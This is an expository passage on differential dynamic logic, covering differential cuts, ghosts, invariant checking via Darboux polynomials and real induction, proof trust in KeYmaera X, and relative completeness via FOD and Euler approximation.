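With a cut, the proof takes two steps. First, `y ≥ 0` stays true because y grows at the rate 1. Then `x ≥ 0` stays true because x grows at the rate y, which is nonnegative. Without cuts and ghosts, no differential invariant works. Any candidate strong enough to imply `x ≥ 0` must contain a polynomial whose leading term has an odd power of x. For large values of x and y, the sign of that polynomial's Lie derivative depends on the sign of x or of y, so the derivative is negative somewhere and the dI rule fails.

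It is hard to guess whether a particular property needs a cut. Platzer had earlier conjectured that a certain collision avoidance property for aircraft could not be proved without one. A computer search through formulas with 252 unknown coefficients found no single invariant for it, which seemed to fit the conjecture. He later found such an invariant, so the conjecture was wrong, although some other properties do need cuts.

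### Differential ghosts

The equation `x′ = −x` describes a quantity that decays in proportion to its size. If x starts positive, it stays positive, because the solution is the starting value times e⁻ᵗ, which approaches zero but never reaches it. The dI rule cannot prove this, because the Lie derivative of x is −x, which is negative exactly where x is positive. Assuming `x > 0` makes the failure certain, since −x is then always negative.

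The proof needs a new variable y with its own differential equation, `y′ = y/2`. This variable is a differential ghost. It corresponds to nothing in the machine and exists only for the proof, which may choose its starting value freely. For a positive x, choose y = 1/√x, so that `xy² = 1` at the start. The Lie derivative of xy² is

`(−x)·y² + x·2y·(y/2)  =  −xy² + xy²  =  0`

so by the dI rule `xy² = 1` stays true. Whenever it is true, x has to be positive, because y² is never negative. When x has decayed to 1/100, for example, y has grown to 10. The ghost turns a claim about a shrinking quantity into a claim about a constant one.

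Platzer and Tan state the ghost rule for equations of the form

`y′ = a(x)·y + b(x)`

where a and b may depend on the original variables but not on y. Without this restriction the rule would be unsound. Take `x′ = 1` starting at x = 0, and add a ghost with `y′ = y²` starting at y = 1. The ghost is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. No solution of the combined system lasts that long, so in the combined system x never reaches 1. In the original system it reaches 1 and keeps growing. A ghost whose equation is linear in y always exists for as long as the original motion does, so adding it cannot cut the motion short.

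Platzer also proved that this example cannot be proved without ghosts, no matter how many cuts the proof uses. Without ghosts, the proof can use only polynomials in x. To separate positive from negative values of x, at some point it needs a polynomial with different signs far to the right and far to the left, and such a polynomial has odd degree. Its Lie derivative along `x′ = −x` also has odd degree, so it is negative at one end, but the dI rule requires it to be nonnegative at both. The open version of the rule allows the proof to ignore the left end, but the derivative is negative at the right end.

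The growth rate 1/2 is easy to calculate. If `y′ = ky` for an unknown number k, the Lie derivative of xy² is (2k − 1)·xy², which is zero when k = 1/2. More generally, if p is a Darboux polynomial, meaning that its Lie derivative is g·p for some polynomial g, the ghost `y′ = −(g/2)·y` keeps py² constant.

*A Deductive Refinement Calculus for Differential-Algebraic Programs* (2026) contains a less obvious case of the same pattern. The motion follows `x′ = −y`, the algebraic equation `xy = 1` must hold at all times, and the claim is that y stays positive. The model contains no differential equation for y. The proof adds a ghost variable z with `z′ = −y²z/2` and must show that `z²y = 1` is preserved, but the Lie derivative of z²y contains the unknown rate y′. Differentiating `xy = 1` gives x·y′ = y², which makes the derivative of z²y zero.

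Ghosts and cuts can also be used to derive the solution of a differential equation. *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2015) combines them with its axiom for solving differential equations. For the braking car, one can add a clock as a ghost, with `t′ = 1` and starting at 0, and write v₀ and x₀ for the starting speed and position. A first cut proves `v = v₀ − bt`, since both sides change at the rate −b. A second cut proves `x = x₀ + v₀t − bt²/2`. Its left side changes at the rate v and its right side at the rate v₀ − bt, which are equal by the first cut. The solution is therefore a differential invariant, usually a much more detailed one than the safety claim needs.

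### Which formulas the dI rule can handle

The dI rule may accept one formula and reject another that describes exactly the same states. Under `x′ = −x`, a point that starts between −5 and 5 stays in that range. The rule accepts this claim when it is written as `x² ≤ 25`, because the Lie derivative of the left side, −2x², is never greater than that of the right side, 0. It rejects `−5 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 5`, because −x would have to be both at least 0 and at most 0 for every x, which is false.

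Platzer compared nine classes of formulas, such as equations only or strict inequalities only, and established 16 relations between them. For each separation he gave a small motion and a true claim that one class can prove and another cannot. These are some of his examples, for proofs that use neither cuts nor ghosts:

| Claim | Motion | A differential invariant that works | What cannot prove it |
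|---|---|---|---|
| `x ≥ 0` | `x′ = 1` | `x ≥ 0` | Any combination of equations and strict inequalities |
| `x > 0` | `x′ = 1` | `x > 0` | Any combination of equations and weak inequalities (≥) |
| `x² + y² = c²` | rotation | `x² + y² = c²` | Any combination of strict inequalities |
| `x = 0` | `x′ = −x` | `−x² ≥ 0` | Any combination of equations |
| `x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0` | `x′ = 1, y′ = y²` | `x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0` | Any single inequality |

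Many of the reasons are geometric. A nontrivial equation describes a thin set, such as a curve in the plane, and finitely many thin sets cannot fill the half-line `x ≥ 0`. Strict inequalities describe sets that exclude their boundary, so they cannot describe a circle, which is all boundary.

The claim `x = 0` is an equation, but its proof needs an inequality. The rule fails for the equation because the Lie derivative of x is −x, which is zero only at x = 0. It works for the equivalent inequality `−x² ≥ 0` because the derivative, 2x², is never negative. For this motion, only trivial equations pass the test, and cuts with further equations do not help.

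Some restrictions on the form of an invariant do not reduce what can be proved. A single equation can replace any combination of equations, since `p = 0 or q = 0` is the same as `pq = 0`, and `p = 0 and q = 0` is the same as `p² + q² = 0`. The resulting polynomial has a higher degree, which makes the arithmetic harder. A weak inequality can also replace an equation, since `p = 0` is the same as `−p² ≥ 0`. Making both replacements in turn can quadruple the degree, and Platzer doubts that this is practical.

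A search program that tries only equations, or only single polynomial inequalities, will fail to prove some true claims however long it runs, unless it can also use cuts or ghosts.

### Where ingenuity enters

Deciding on a candidate invariant is harder than checking it. The check consists of computing the candidate's Lie derivative, which is routine algebra, and then settling a question of real arithmetic.

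The first decision is which formula to use. For the oscillator it was the energy, and for the accelerating car it was the controller's test with the remaining time included. As with loop invariants, both come from knowing why the system is safe. One can write a template with open coefficients and use quantifier elimination to decide whether any choice of them works, but someone still has to choose the template's shape. For the oscillator, Platzer counts at least 23 quantifiers in the formula from a template of degree 2 and at least 128 for degree 4. The worst-case complexity of quantifier elimination grows doubly exponentially. The energy condition has degree 4, because ω counts as a variable in `ω²x²`, so the degree-2 template would not contain it.

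Cuts replace one complicated formula with several simple ones, which usually makes the search easier, but their order matters. The terms that could give a derivative the wrong sign suggest what to prove first. In the example with y⁵, trying to prove `x³ ≥ −1` first fails because y⁵ could make the derivative negative, so it makes sense to determine the sign of y⁵ before trying again.

Using a ghost means choosing an equation for the new variable and a formula that links it to the old ones. For `x′ = −x`, the calculation above gives the equation, but only after someone has thought of keeping xy² constant.

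*Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* (Platzer and Tan, 2020) describes finding succinct invariants as the remaining practical challenge. Numerical computation can supply them for linear equations over a fixed time span, starting from a closed and bounded set of states. The method in *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) uses any sufficiently accurate approximation of the solution that linear arithmetic can express, such as one made of straight pieces. A differential invariant then certifies the approximation's accuracy, so nobody has to trust the program that produced it.

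The invariant is a bound on the distance between the true state and the approximation:

`distance  ≤  h·(2r + s − 1)`

Here h is a small number that reflects the accuracy of the approximation, and r and s are ghosts with the equations `r′ = Lr` and `s′ = Ls + r`, where L is a bound on the size of the coefficients. The ghosts start at 1 and 0, so the permitted error starts at h. Errors in a linear system can grow exponentially, but the ghosts do too, so the formula needs no exponential function. All the expressions in the formula are linear, so the proof ends in linear arithmetic, which has efficient decision procedures that also produce checkable proofs.

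Qian and Platzer prove that this method succeeds for every true claim in the class that describes an open set. Using a related construction that needs a limited amount of nonlinear arithmetic, KeYmaera X certified the computed motion of a two-variable example over two time units with an error of about 0.004. An earlier result extends part of this to nonlinear equations. If an approximation is accurate, dL can prove that it is, although the arithmetic takes much more computation. The approximation covers only a fixed time span, so a controller that runs indefinitely still needs a loop invariant to connect one span to the next.

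## Can a machine decide whether a proposed invariant is correct?

A formula that the dI rule fails to prove may still be an invariant, as `x > 0` is under `x′ = −x`. So a failed attempt doesn't show whether to look for a better formula or a better proof of the same one.

A computer can decide whether a proposed invariant is correct when the differential equations are polynomial. *Computing Semi-algebraic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (Liu, Zhan and Zhao, 2011) gives a procedure that takes a differential equation, a domain constraint and a formula of real arithmetic, and decides whether the formula is an invariant. Earlier tests either were complete only for special shapes, such as linear or convex sets, or required infinitely many conditions. In 2018 Platzer and Tan proved that the axioms of dL are enough to prove or disprove any proposed invariant of this kind.

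These results are about checking only. Somebody, or some program, has to propose the formula first.

### Darboux polynomials

The simplest case is an equation `p = 0` where p is a Darboux polynomial, meaning that `p′ = g·p` for some polynomial g, called the cofactor. Differentiating again gives `p″ = g′p + gp′ = (g′ + g²)p`. Every higher Lie derivative is likewise a polynomial multiple of p, so they are all zero wherever p is zero. Along a solution of a polynomial differential equation, p is an analytic function of time, so its value and derivatives at one moment determine its later values. Therefore, if p starts at zero, it stays zero.

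The first Lie derivative alone would not be enough. In the previous section's counterexample, with `x′ = 1` and `y′ = y`, both `−(x − y)²` and its first Lie derivative are zero at the origin. The second Lie derivative there is −2, so the solution starting at the origin leaves the line x = y immediately.

Platzer and Tan work with this system:

```
u′ = −v + (u/4)(1 − u² − v²)
v′ =  u + (v/4)(1 − u² − v²)
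```

The terms −v and u turn the point (u, v) around the origin. The other terms push it outwards if it is inside the unit circle and inwards if it is outside. For `p = 1 − u² − v²` the Lie derivative is

```
p′ = −2u·u′ − 2v·v′
   = 2uv − (u²/2)·p − 2uv − (v²/2)·p
   = −((u² + v²)/2)·p
```

So p is a Darboux polynomial with cofactor `−(u² + v²)/2`, and a point that starts on the circle stays on it.

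The same identity proves that a point inside the circle stays inside, so `p > 0` remains true. The dI rule cannot prove this directly because p shrinks as the point spirals outwards. From (1/8, 1/8), p falls from 31/32 to about 0.0014 in 20 time units. The ghost `y′ = −(g/2)·y` from the previous section grows as p shrinks. If it starts so that `py² = 1`, it reaches about 27 in the same time, and py² is still 1.

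The inequality `p′ ≥ g·p` is enough to preserve `p ≥ 0`. The proof uses two ghost variables. The first, `y`, starts positive and follows `y′ = −g·y`, so the Lie derivative of `py` is `(p′ − g·p)·y`, which is nonnegative while `y` is positive. The second, `z`, follows `z′ = (g/2)·z` and keeps `yz² = 1`, so `y` stays positive.

### Finitely many derivatives are enough

Many invariants do not come from Darboux polynomials. Take a car that rolls without friction, so that `x′ = v` and `v′ = 0`. If it stands still at position 0, it stays there, so `x = 0 ∧ v = 0` is an invariant. Written as one equation it is `x² + v² = 0`, and the Lie derivatives are

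```
p = x² + v²,   p′ = 2xv,   p″ = 2v²,   p‴ = 0
```

Since 2xv is not a multiple of `x² + v²`, p is not a Darboux polynomial. But the third derivative is zero, so nothing new can appear after it. In general the derivatives need not reach zero, but at some point the next one is a combination of the earlier ones:

`p⁽ᴺ⁾  =  g₀·p + g₁·p′ + … + gₙ₋₁·p⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾`   (with n = N)

where the cofactors g₀, g₁ and so on are polynomials. The smallest such N, counting from 1, is the rank of p. A Darboux polynomial has rank 1, and the example has rank 3.

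The ideal generated by a set of polynomials contains every polynomial that one can build by multiplying members of the set by any polynomials and adding the results. The ideal generated by p may grow when p′ is added to the set, and again when p″ is added, but Hilbert's basis theorem implies that it stops growing after finitely many steps, so N always exists. Liu and colleagues also prove that once a derivative adds nothing to the ideal, no later one does, which follows from differentiating both sides of the equation above. A program can therefore compute the derivatives one by one and stop at the first that adds nothing.

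Without a domain constraint, this gives an exact test:

p stays zero from a state if and only if `p, p′, …, p⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾` are all zero there.

If p and its first N − 1 derivatives are all zero, so are all the later derivatives, and p stays zero. If p is zero but one of those derivatives is not, p moves away from zero at once. So `p = 0` is an invariant exactly when it implies the other N − 1 equations, which is a question of real arithmetic. For the standing car the implication holds, since `x² + v² = 0` forces both x and v to be zero. For the weaker formula `x = 0`, x and its derivatives are x, v and 0, and `x = 0` does not imply `v = 0`. A car passing position 0 at speed 1 is a counterexample.

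Khalil Ghorbal and Platzer published this characterisation in 2014 and called such invariants differential radical invariants. It also gives the exact set of starting states from which an equation stays true, so nobody has to find an invariant to decide whether an equation holds throughout a motion. Platzer and Tan extend this to whole programs, including loops, whose tests and domain constraints only require certain polynomials to be nonzero. For these programs they can compute a polynomial q such that the claim is true exactly where `q = 0`. The car's controller is outside this class because its test compares two quantities with ≥.

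### How ghosts prove it

The argument above uses Taylor series, but the axioms of dL do not include them. The proof in dL instead treats the list `p, p′, …, p⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾` as a vector. The derivative of each entry is the next entry, except that the derivative of the last is a combination of all the entries. The claim is that if all the entries start at zero, they stay at zero.

The 2018 proof used a number of ghosts that grew with the square of the list's length. In the 2020 version, Platzer and Tan need only two, however long the list is. They replace the vector with the negative of its squared length, which is at least zero only if every entry is zero. For the standing car, x and v themselves can serve as the entries:

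```
q  = −(x² + v²)
q′ = −2xv  ≥  2q
```

The condition `q′ ≥ g·q` holds with g = 2 because `q′ − 2q = x² + v² + (x − v)²`, which is never negative. The two ghosts described earlier therefore prove that `q ≥ 0` stays true. A suitable g always exists, such as 1 plus the sum of the squares of all the coefficients that express the derivatives in terms of the entries. In the example, the only nonzero coefficient is the 1 in `x′ = v`, so g = 2.

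### Inequalities

For `p ≥ 0`, the motion can leave the set only at a state where `p = 0`. If the first nonzero Lie derivative of `p` at that state is positive, the motion enters the region `p > 0`, and if it is negative, the motion leaves the set. If the first N derivatives are all zero, `p` stays zero, which satisfies `p ≥ 0` but not `p > 0`.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with `x′ = −2y, y′ = x²` and the polynomial `p = x + y²`, whose first Lie derivative is `2y(x² − 1)`. At (−1, 1), both p and p′ are zero, so the second derivative is needed. It is 8, so the motion enters the region where p is positive. At (−1/4, 1/2), p is also zero, but p′ is −15/16, so the motion leaves the set `p ≥ 0`, which is therefore not an invariant.

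A motion makes local progress into a set P from a given state if it stays in P for some short time after leaving that state. If P is described by a formula of real arithmetic, checking finitely many derivatives is enough to decide this. The motion makes progress into "A and B" exactly when it makes progress into both A and B, and into "A or B" exactly when it makes progress into at least one of them.

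But local progress from every state in P does not make P an invariant. In the (u, v) system, every point in the disc of radius 1/2 without its edge stays in the disc for a short time, because it starts some distance from the edge. Yet every point except the origin spirals outwards and eventually leaves the disc.

Because time has no next moment, Platzer and Tan use real induction. Suppose a motion starts in P and is outside P at some later time. Then there is a moment t before which the motion was always in P and which marks the beginning of the trouble. Either the state at t is already outside P, or it is still in P and the motion leaves P immediately afterwards. Two conditions exclude these possibilities:

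```
Forwards:    from every state in P, the motion stays in P for a short time
Backwards:   from every state outside P, the reversed motion
             x′ = −f(x) stays outside P for a short time
```

The disc without its edge violates the second condition because the point (−1/2, 0) is outside the set and the reversed motion from there immediately enters it. With its edge, the disc violates the first condition instead, because the point (1/2, 0) is in the set and the motion from there immediately leaves it.

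Each condition becomes a formula of real arithmetic, which quantifier elimination can decide. A negative answer is as reliable as a positive one, because motion along a polynomial differential equation makes local progress either into P or into its complement and can't switch between them infinitely often in a short time. A state that violates a condition is therefore a real counterexample, and Platzer and Tan show how to turn it into a disproof in dL.

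As with `x ≤ m` for the car, the disproof concerns only the proposed formula, and the system may still be safe.

Checking a loop invariant J means proving `J → [α]J`, which the axioms reduce to claims about differential equations. Each claim may need its own differential invariant, as the accelerating car did. If a proposal includes both J and the differential invariants, a computer can decide whether together they prove this formula. If it includes only J, a failed check may just mean that a differential invariant is missing.

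### The price of a complete test

The general test can be slow. The known upper bounds on the rank of a polynomial in n variables are doubly exponential in n² ln n, and quantifier elimination takes additional time. The general test also works for the unit disc, but the Darboux argument needs only one short calculation. A practical prover therefore tries simple rules before the complete one.

Simmons and Platzer (2023), in *Differential Elimination and Algebraic Invariants of Polynomial Dynamical Systems*, look for faster ways to test whether proposed equations are invariant. Checking whether one polynomial is a combination of others usually means computing a Gröbner basis, a standardised set of generators, which can take doubly exponential effort in the number of variables. Simmons and Platzer use weaker descriptions that take only singly exponential effort to compute. They also replace real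 numbers with complex ones, which are often easier to compute with, when this can't change the answer. The replacement is safe if every polynomial that is zero at all the real solutions of the equations is also zero at all the complex ones. The unit circle has this property, but the equation `x² + v² = 0` doesn't, because the polynomial x is zero at its only real solution, the origin, but not at the complex solution x = 1, v = i.

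### Exponentials, sines and cosines

The 2020 article also allows formulas to contain Noetherian functions. These come in finite lists in which the derivative of every function is a polynomial in the variables and the functions on the list. The exponential function forms a list by itself, since it is its own derivative. Sine and cosine have to come together, because each appears in the derivative of the other. The chain of ideals still stops growing for such functions, so dL can still reduce every question about an invariant to arithmetic. (The arithmetic may then be undecidable, which a later section takes up.)

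Invariants can express more when they may include sine and cosine. The equation `u² + v² = 1` places a point on the circle but does not determine its speed or direction. With sine and cosine, Platzer and Tan prove that a point starting at (1, 0) satisfies `u = cos t` and `v = sin t`, so it moves anticlockwise and completes each turn in 2π time units. Let c and s be the differences `u − cos t` and `v − sin t`. On the circle, `c′ = −s` and `s′ = c`, so if both start at zero, both stay at zero. Besides the derivatives of sine and cosine, the proof needs only cos 0 = 1 and sin 0 = 0. The general method would also work on the single equation `c² + s² = 0`, but that equation has rank 3, and Platzer and Tan report that its cofactors are too large to fit on a page.

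### Who has to be trusted

*Pegasus* (Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of building these checks into a theorem prover. The HHL prover, which implements a related logic for hybrid systems, runs the procedure of Liu and colleagues as an outside program and accepts its answer. Anyone who relies on the result also has to trust that program, including its algebra and arithmetic. Even published methods have contained errors. Besides the 2004 barrier certificate proposal, Liu and colleagues name a second method for inequalities that used unsound conditions at the boundary.

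KeYmaera X instead rebuilds each check as a proof from the axioms. The code that computes derivatives, ranks and cofactors stays outside the prover's small trusted core. The core itself needs only a few principles about differential equations, and Platzer and Tan trace each one to a familiar mathematical fact:

| Principle | The fact behind it |
|---|---|
| dI rule | The mean value theorem |
| Differential cut | The beginning of a solution is also a solution |
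| Differential ghost | The existence theorem for solutions (Picard–Lindelöf) |
| Continuity | From every state, a solution exists for some time |
| Uniqueness | From every state, there is only one solution |
| Reversal | Running the reversed equation retraces the motion |
| Real induction | The real numbers have no gaps |

The final arithmetic is a weak point in these proofs. KeYmaera X can check certificates for this kind of arithmetic, so in principle it doesn't need to trust an outside solver. But Sogokon and colleagues report that generating the certificates is competitive only with second-tier quantifier elimination, so users who need speed still have to trust one.

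Because KeYmaera X rebuilds the proof, it doesn't matter where an invariant came from. Pegasus, a program that Sogokon and colleagues describe, searches for differential invariants with numerical methods and heuristics that may be wrong, and KeYmaera X checks everything it proposes. KeYmaera X can check a colleague's guess or a neural network's output in the same way. Pegasus also passes on hints about how it found an invariant, which help KeYmaera X find a short proof. A wrong hint or invariant wastes time but can't lead to a false theorem.

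The check has to be exact because a small numerical error can turn a correct invariant into an incorrect one. Suppose a numerical search in the (u, v) system returns 0.9999 instead of 1 for the square of the circle's radius. The formula `u² + v² = 0.9999` is not an invariant, because points on that circle drift outwards, with u² + v² increasing at a rate of only about 0.00005. A simulation could easily miss this, but the exact check rejects the formula. The inequality `u² + v² ≤ 1.0001` would pass, since points outside the unit circle move inwards, and it would be just as useful for many safety claims.

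## What do the relative completeness theorems prove?

A computer can check a proposed invariant, but that doesn't settle whether every safe machine has a suitable one, or whether the rules of dL can always finish the proof once someone supplies it. Both would be true if dL were complete. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that it is not, and that no other set of rules could be. Platzer instead proved dL complete relative to two smaller logics, which means that every valid dL formula has a proof if we may use all the valid formulas of either one.

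### Why no set of rules proves everything

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no sound and effective calculus proves every truth about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A calculus is effective if a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. Any logic that can define the whole numbers has the same limitation.

Real arithmetic cannot define them. A formula of real arithmetic with one variable describes finitely many points and intervals, and the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points. But it takes only one loop to define them:

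`⟨x := 0; (x := x + 1)*⟩ x = n`

This formula is true if some run of the program ends with x = n, so it is true for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and false for every other real number.

One motion without a loop is enough as well. Platzer uses a rotation with a clock τ, started at s = 0, c = 1 and τ = 0:

`⟨s′ = c, c′ = −s, τ′ = 1⟩ (s = 0 ∧ τ = n)`

The solution for s is the sine of τ, so the formula is true exactly for n = 0, π, 2π and so on. This is the same copy of the whole numbers that makes real arithmetic with sine undecidable, although the formula contains no sine. In this copy π stands for 1, addition works as usual, and to multiply two numbers we divide their ordinary product by π, so 2π times 3π gives 6π. We can define π in the logic as the smallest positive number for which the formula is true. If c also started at 0, s would stay at 0 and the formula would be true for every real n ≥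 0.

The discrete and continuous parts of dL each contain valid formulas that have no proof in its calculus. Adding axioms can't make the calculus complete, since Gödel's theorem also applies to the enlarged calculus.

This makes it hard to judge whether dL has the right rules, because Gödel's theorem would also apply to dL without the loop rule. In his lecture slides *Complete Axiomatization of Differential Dynamic Logic*, Platzer presents the theorem and then asks whether any proof rules are missing. To answer that, we need a way to distinguish gaps in the rules from the incompleteness that every set of rules shares.

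### Completeness relative to the data

Stephen Cook found such a way for ordinary programs in the 1970s, and David Harel and colleagues extended it to dynamic logic. They assumed an oracle that correctly answers every question about the data a program works with. For programs that compute with whole numbers, these are questions of whole-number arithmetic. Cook and Harel's group proved that the program rules, together with the oracle's answers, can prove every valid formula about such programs. So if we can't prove one of these formulas, we are missing a fact about whole numbers rather than a program rule.

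dL cannot be complete relative to real arithmetic, although that would be the direct analogue for hybrid programs, whose data are real numbers. Quantifier elimination decides real arithmetic, so completeness relative to it would make dL complete without an oracle, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

A very small program shows what goes wrong. The formula

`[(x := x + 1)*] x ≠ y`

is true exactly when y − x is none of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. No formula of real arithmetic is equivalent to it, because such a formula would define the whole numbers. The program only ever adds 1, so the arithmetic is trivial and the difficulty comes entirely from the repetition. Platzer concludes that the dynamics cause the incompleteness of hybrid systems, and he therefore assumes an oracle for part of the dynamics.

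### Two theorems

The smaller logic can be the continuous part of dL or the discrete part.

FOD, the first-order logic of differential equations, consists of real arithmetic plus formulas of the form `[x′ = f(x)] F`, where F is a formula of real arithmetic. "And", "or", "not" and quantifiers can combine any of these formulas. FOD has no assignments, tests, choices or loops.

- **Continuous relative completeness.** Every valid dL formula has a proof from the axioms of dL and finitely many valid formulas of FOD.
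- **Discrete relative completeness.** Every valid dL formula has a proof from the axioms of dL, one further axiom about Euler approximation, and finitely many valid formulas of the discrete fragment, which is dL without differential equations.

Platzer proved the continuous theorem in his 2008 article and proved it again in 2012 for a simpler set of axioms. The discrete theorem, also from 2012, answered a question the 2008 article had left open. Both theorems cover every dL formula, including diamond formulas and nested combinations of boxes and diamonds.

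### The invariant that always exists

Most of the continuous theorem's proof is routine. The axioms for assignment, test, choice and sequence replace programs with smaller ones. Another axiom removes domain constraints, which FOD lacks. It lets the motion run without the constraint Q, then runs the reversed equation back to the starting time. The claim has to hold at the end of the motion only if Q was true all the way back.

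That leaves the loops. Suppose `A → [α*]P` is valid. One candidate for the loop invariant J is the formula `[α*]P` itself:

```
Start:   A → [α*]P             this is the claim, which is valid by assumption
Step:    [α*]P → [α][α*]P      if P holds after any number of passes,
                               then after one pass the same is still true
Goal:    [α*]P → P             the number of passes may be zero
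```

All three formulas are valid, so every safe loop has a loop invariant. This invariant is true in exactly the states from which no run of the loop can violate P. It is the weakest invariant that proves the claim, since every other such invariant implies it.

The car's invariant, `v² ≤ 2b(m − x)`, is true in exactly the same states as `[α*]P` if b and the reaction time are positive and A and the speed are not negative. So an engineer who works out the stopping distance has found a formula equivalent to `[α*]P` that doesn't mention the loop.

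That is a large improvement, because using `[α*]P` itself makes no progress: its Start condition is the claim we set out to prove. The proof needs an equivalent formula without the loop, and the main part of proving the continuous theorem is showing that FOD always contains one.

### Packing a run into one number

Platzer defines, for each program, a formula of FOD that is true if the program has a run from state x to state w. Most cases follow the meaning of the program directly. (For an assignment, all the other variables keep their values.)

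| Program | Formula for a run from x to w |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | `w = e` |
| `?Q` | `w = x ∧ Q` |
| `x′ = f(x)` | `⟨x′ = f(x)⟩ x = w` |
| `α ∪ β` | α has a run from x to w, or β has one |
| `α; β` | for some state z, α has a run from x to z and β has one from z to w |

For a loop, the formula has to express that there is a list of states from x to w in which α leads from each state to the next. The list can have any length, but a formula has a fixed length and the quantifiers of FOD range over single real numbers, so one real number has to encode the whole list in a way that lets the formula recover every entry.

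Gödel solved the same problem for whole numbers by encoding a list as a product of prime powers. The list 2, 0, 1 becomes 2² × 3⁰ × 5¹ = 20, and factorising 20 gives back the entries. This method fails for real numbers because they have no unique factorisation. A single differential equation can't provide the encoding either, because its solutions are differentiable, and a theorem by Morayne implies that no differentiable function maps the real line onto the whole plane.

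Platzer interleaves binary digits instead. Take a loop that halves x on each pass and starts at 1/2. Its first three states are

```
1/2  =  0.100
1/4  =  0.010
1/8  =  0.001
```

Writing the three first digits, then the three second digits, then the three third digits gives the binary number 0.100010001, or 273/512, which encodes the whole run. In a list of n numbers, digit i of entry j moves to position n(i − 1) + j. The same scheme works for numbers with infinitely many digits, and if a state has several variables, all their values go into the list.

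To recover the entries, FOD has to define binary digits, which it can do using whole numbers and powers of 2. The rotation provides the whole numbers. The equation `x′ = x·ln 2`, started at 1, reaches 2ⁱ at time i, and ln 2 is the time that `x′ = x` takes to grow from 1 to 2. Digit i of a positive number a is then the whole part of twice the fractional part of 2ⁱ⁻¹·a. For the third digit of 5/8, 2²·5/8 is 2.5, its fractional part is 0.5, and doubling that gives 1, which matches the binary form of 5/8, 0.101.

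With this code, FOD can express the loop invariant:

`J  =  for all w, if α* has a run from x to w, then P is true in w`

The Start and Goal conditions are now formulas of FOD, so we can take them as given under the theorem. The Step condition `J → [α]J` still contains a program, but α has one loop fewer than α*, so we can repeat the method until no loops remain. A diamond formula about a loop needs a countdown instead of an invariant. If P is reachable in n more passes, then after one well-chosen pass it is reachable in n − 1. We can express this with the code for runs too.

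J is impractical because, for the car, it is a statement about coded lists of positions and speeds, whereas an engineer would write one inequality. Proving that J holds at the start is also no easier than proving the original claim, because `A → J` is that claim translated into FOD. The proof relies on the oracle for this formula.

### Replacing motion with small steps

The discrete theorem needs a way to turn a claim about a differential equation into one about an ordinary program. Leonhard Euler's method approximates the motion `x′ = f(x)` by many short steps:

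`(x := x + h·f(x))*`

Each pass moves x in a straight line for time h, at the rate f gives at the start of the step. This only approximates the motion, and it is not obvious what one can prove about the motion from it.

The rotation `x′ = y, y′ = −x` shows the problems. One Euler step leads from (x, y) to (x + hy, y − hx), and

```
(x + hy)² + (y − hx)²  =  x² + 2hxy + h²y² + y² − 2hxy + h²x²
                       =  (1 + h²)(x² + y²)
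```

The true motion keeps x² + y² constant, but each Euler step of size h multiplies it by 1 + h², so the approximation spirals outwards however small h is.

**A step size that works for a short motion may fail for a longer one.** For a point moving around the unit circle, x² + y² always stays below 1.1. With h = 0.01, the approximation exceeds 1.1 after 954 steps, or about one and a half turns. With h = 0.001, it stays below 1.1 for about fifteen turns. A smaller step only delays the failure, so the step size has to depend on how long the motion lasts.

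**An approximation can satisfy a false claim.** Suppose a point moves around the unit circle from (1, 0), and the claim is that x² + y² > 1 whenever x ≤ 0. The claim is false, because x² + y² stays exactly 1. But every Euler approximation satisfies it, at any step size, because the first step takes it outside the circle. Platzer uses this example to show that the approximations must stay in the right region and also keep some distance from its edge.

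The axiom that he adds to dL takes both problems into account. It applies if F describes an open set:

```
[x′ = f(x)] F   ↔   for every time limit t ≥ 0
                    there are a tolerance δ > 0 and a step size h₀ > 0
                    such that for every h between 0 and h₀:
                    [(x := x + h·f(x))*] (t ≥ 0 → F is true at every

point closer to x than δ)
```

The differential equation includes a clock with `t′ = −1`, so each pass also lowers t by h, and the requirement no longer applies once t is negative.

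The false claim about the rotation now fails the test. The approximation approaches the circle as h shrinks, so no fixed tolerance works for all small steps.

The order of the quantifiers matters too, because it lets the tolerance depend on the time limit. For example, the solution of `x′ = −x` starting at 1 always satisfies `x > 0`, but its distance from the edge of the region at time t is e⁻ᵗ, which eventually falls below any fixed δ. An axiom that required one tolerance for all times could not prove that `x > 0` always holds.

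Platzer justifies the axiom with a standard estimate of Euler's error. If the motion lasts for time t, the error is at most

`(h/2) · M · (e^(Lt) − 1)/L`

where M is the largest acceleration along the way and L limits how fast f can vary near the path. The bound grows exponentially with t, but for a fixed t it shrinks in proportion to h. For one turn on the unit circle with h = 0.01 the bound is about 2.7, while the true error is about 0.03. This doesn't matter, because the argument needs only the fact that the error tends to zero, and nobody has to calculate M or L.

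Suppose the true motion stays in F until time t. Its path is then a closed and bounded subset of the open set F, so it keeps a positive distance from the states where F is false. Take half that distance as the tolerance. With small enough steps, the approximation error is less than the tolerance, so the approximations also stay at least that far from the states where F is false. Conversely, if all approximations with small steps stay at least the tolerance away from those states, the true state also satisfies F because the approximations converge to it.

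This argument covers only durations for which the motion exists, and the axiom as Platzer printed it in 2012 needs the same restriction. If x starts at 1 and follows `x′ = x²`, it becomes infinite at time 1. For a clock u that starts at 0 and runs alongside, the claim `u < 2` is true, since no motion lasts that long. But the Euler program continues past time 1, and with a time limit of 3 it makes u larger than 2. To fix this, the axiom should consider only time limits t up to which all approximations with small steps stay within some common bound. This condition holds exactly when the solution lasts until t, and the discrete fragment can express it.

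### Claims that include their boundary

The axiom does not apply directly to the claim that a rotating point stays in the disc `x² + y² ≤ 1`, because the disc includes its edge and a point that starts there leaves the disc with its first Euler step. The dI rule proved this claim in one line, but the discrete theorem needs a proof that also works where the dI rule fails.

Platzer enlarges the disc slightly. A point lies in the disc exactly when, for every η > 0, it is closer than η to some point of the disc. The claim is therefore equivalent to infinitely many weaker claims, one for each η, which the single quantifier "for every η > 0" expresses. Each enlarged disc excludes its edge, so the axiom applies.

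Any other formula of real arithmetic is equivalent to a conjunction of parts of the form "O or C", where O is open (it excludes its boundary) and C is closed (it includes its boundary). Enlarging only C makes every part open. In this way, the axiom translates every formula of FOD into an equivalent one about programs without differential equations.

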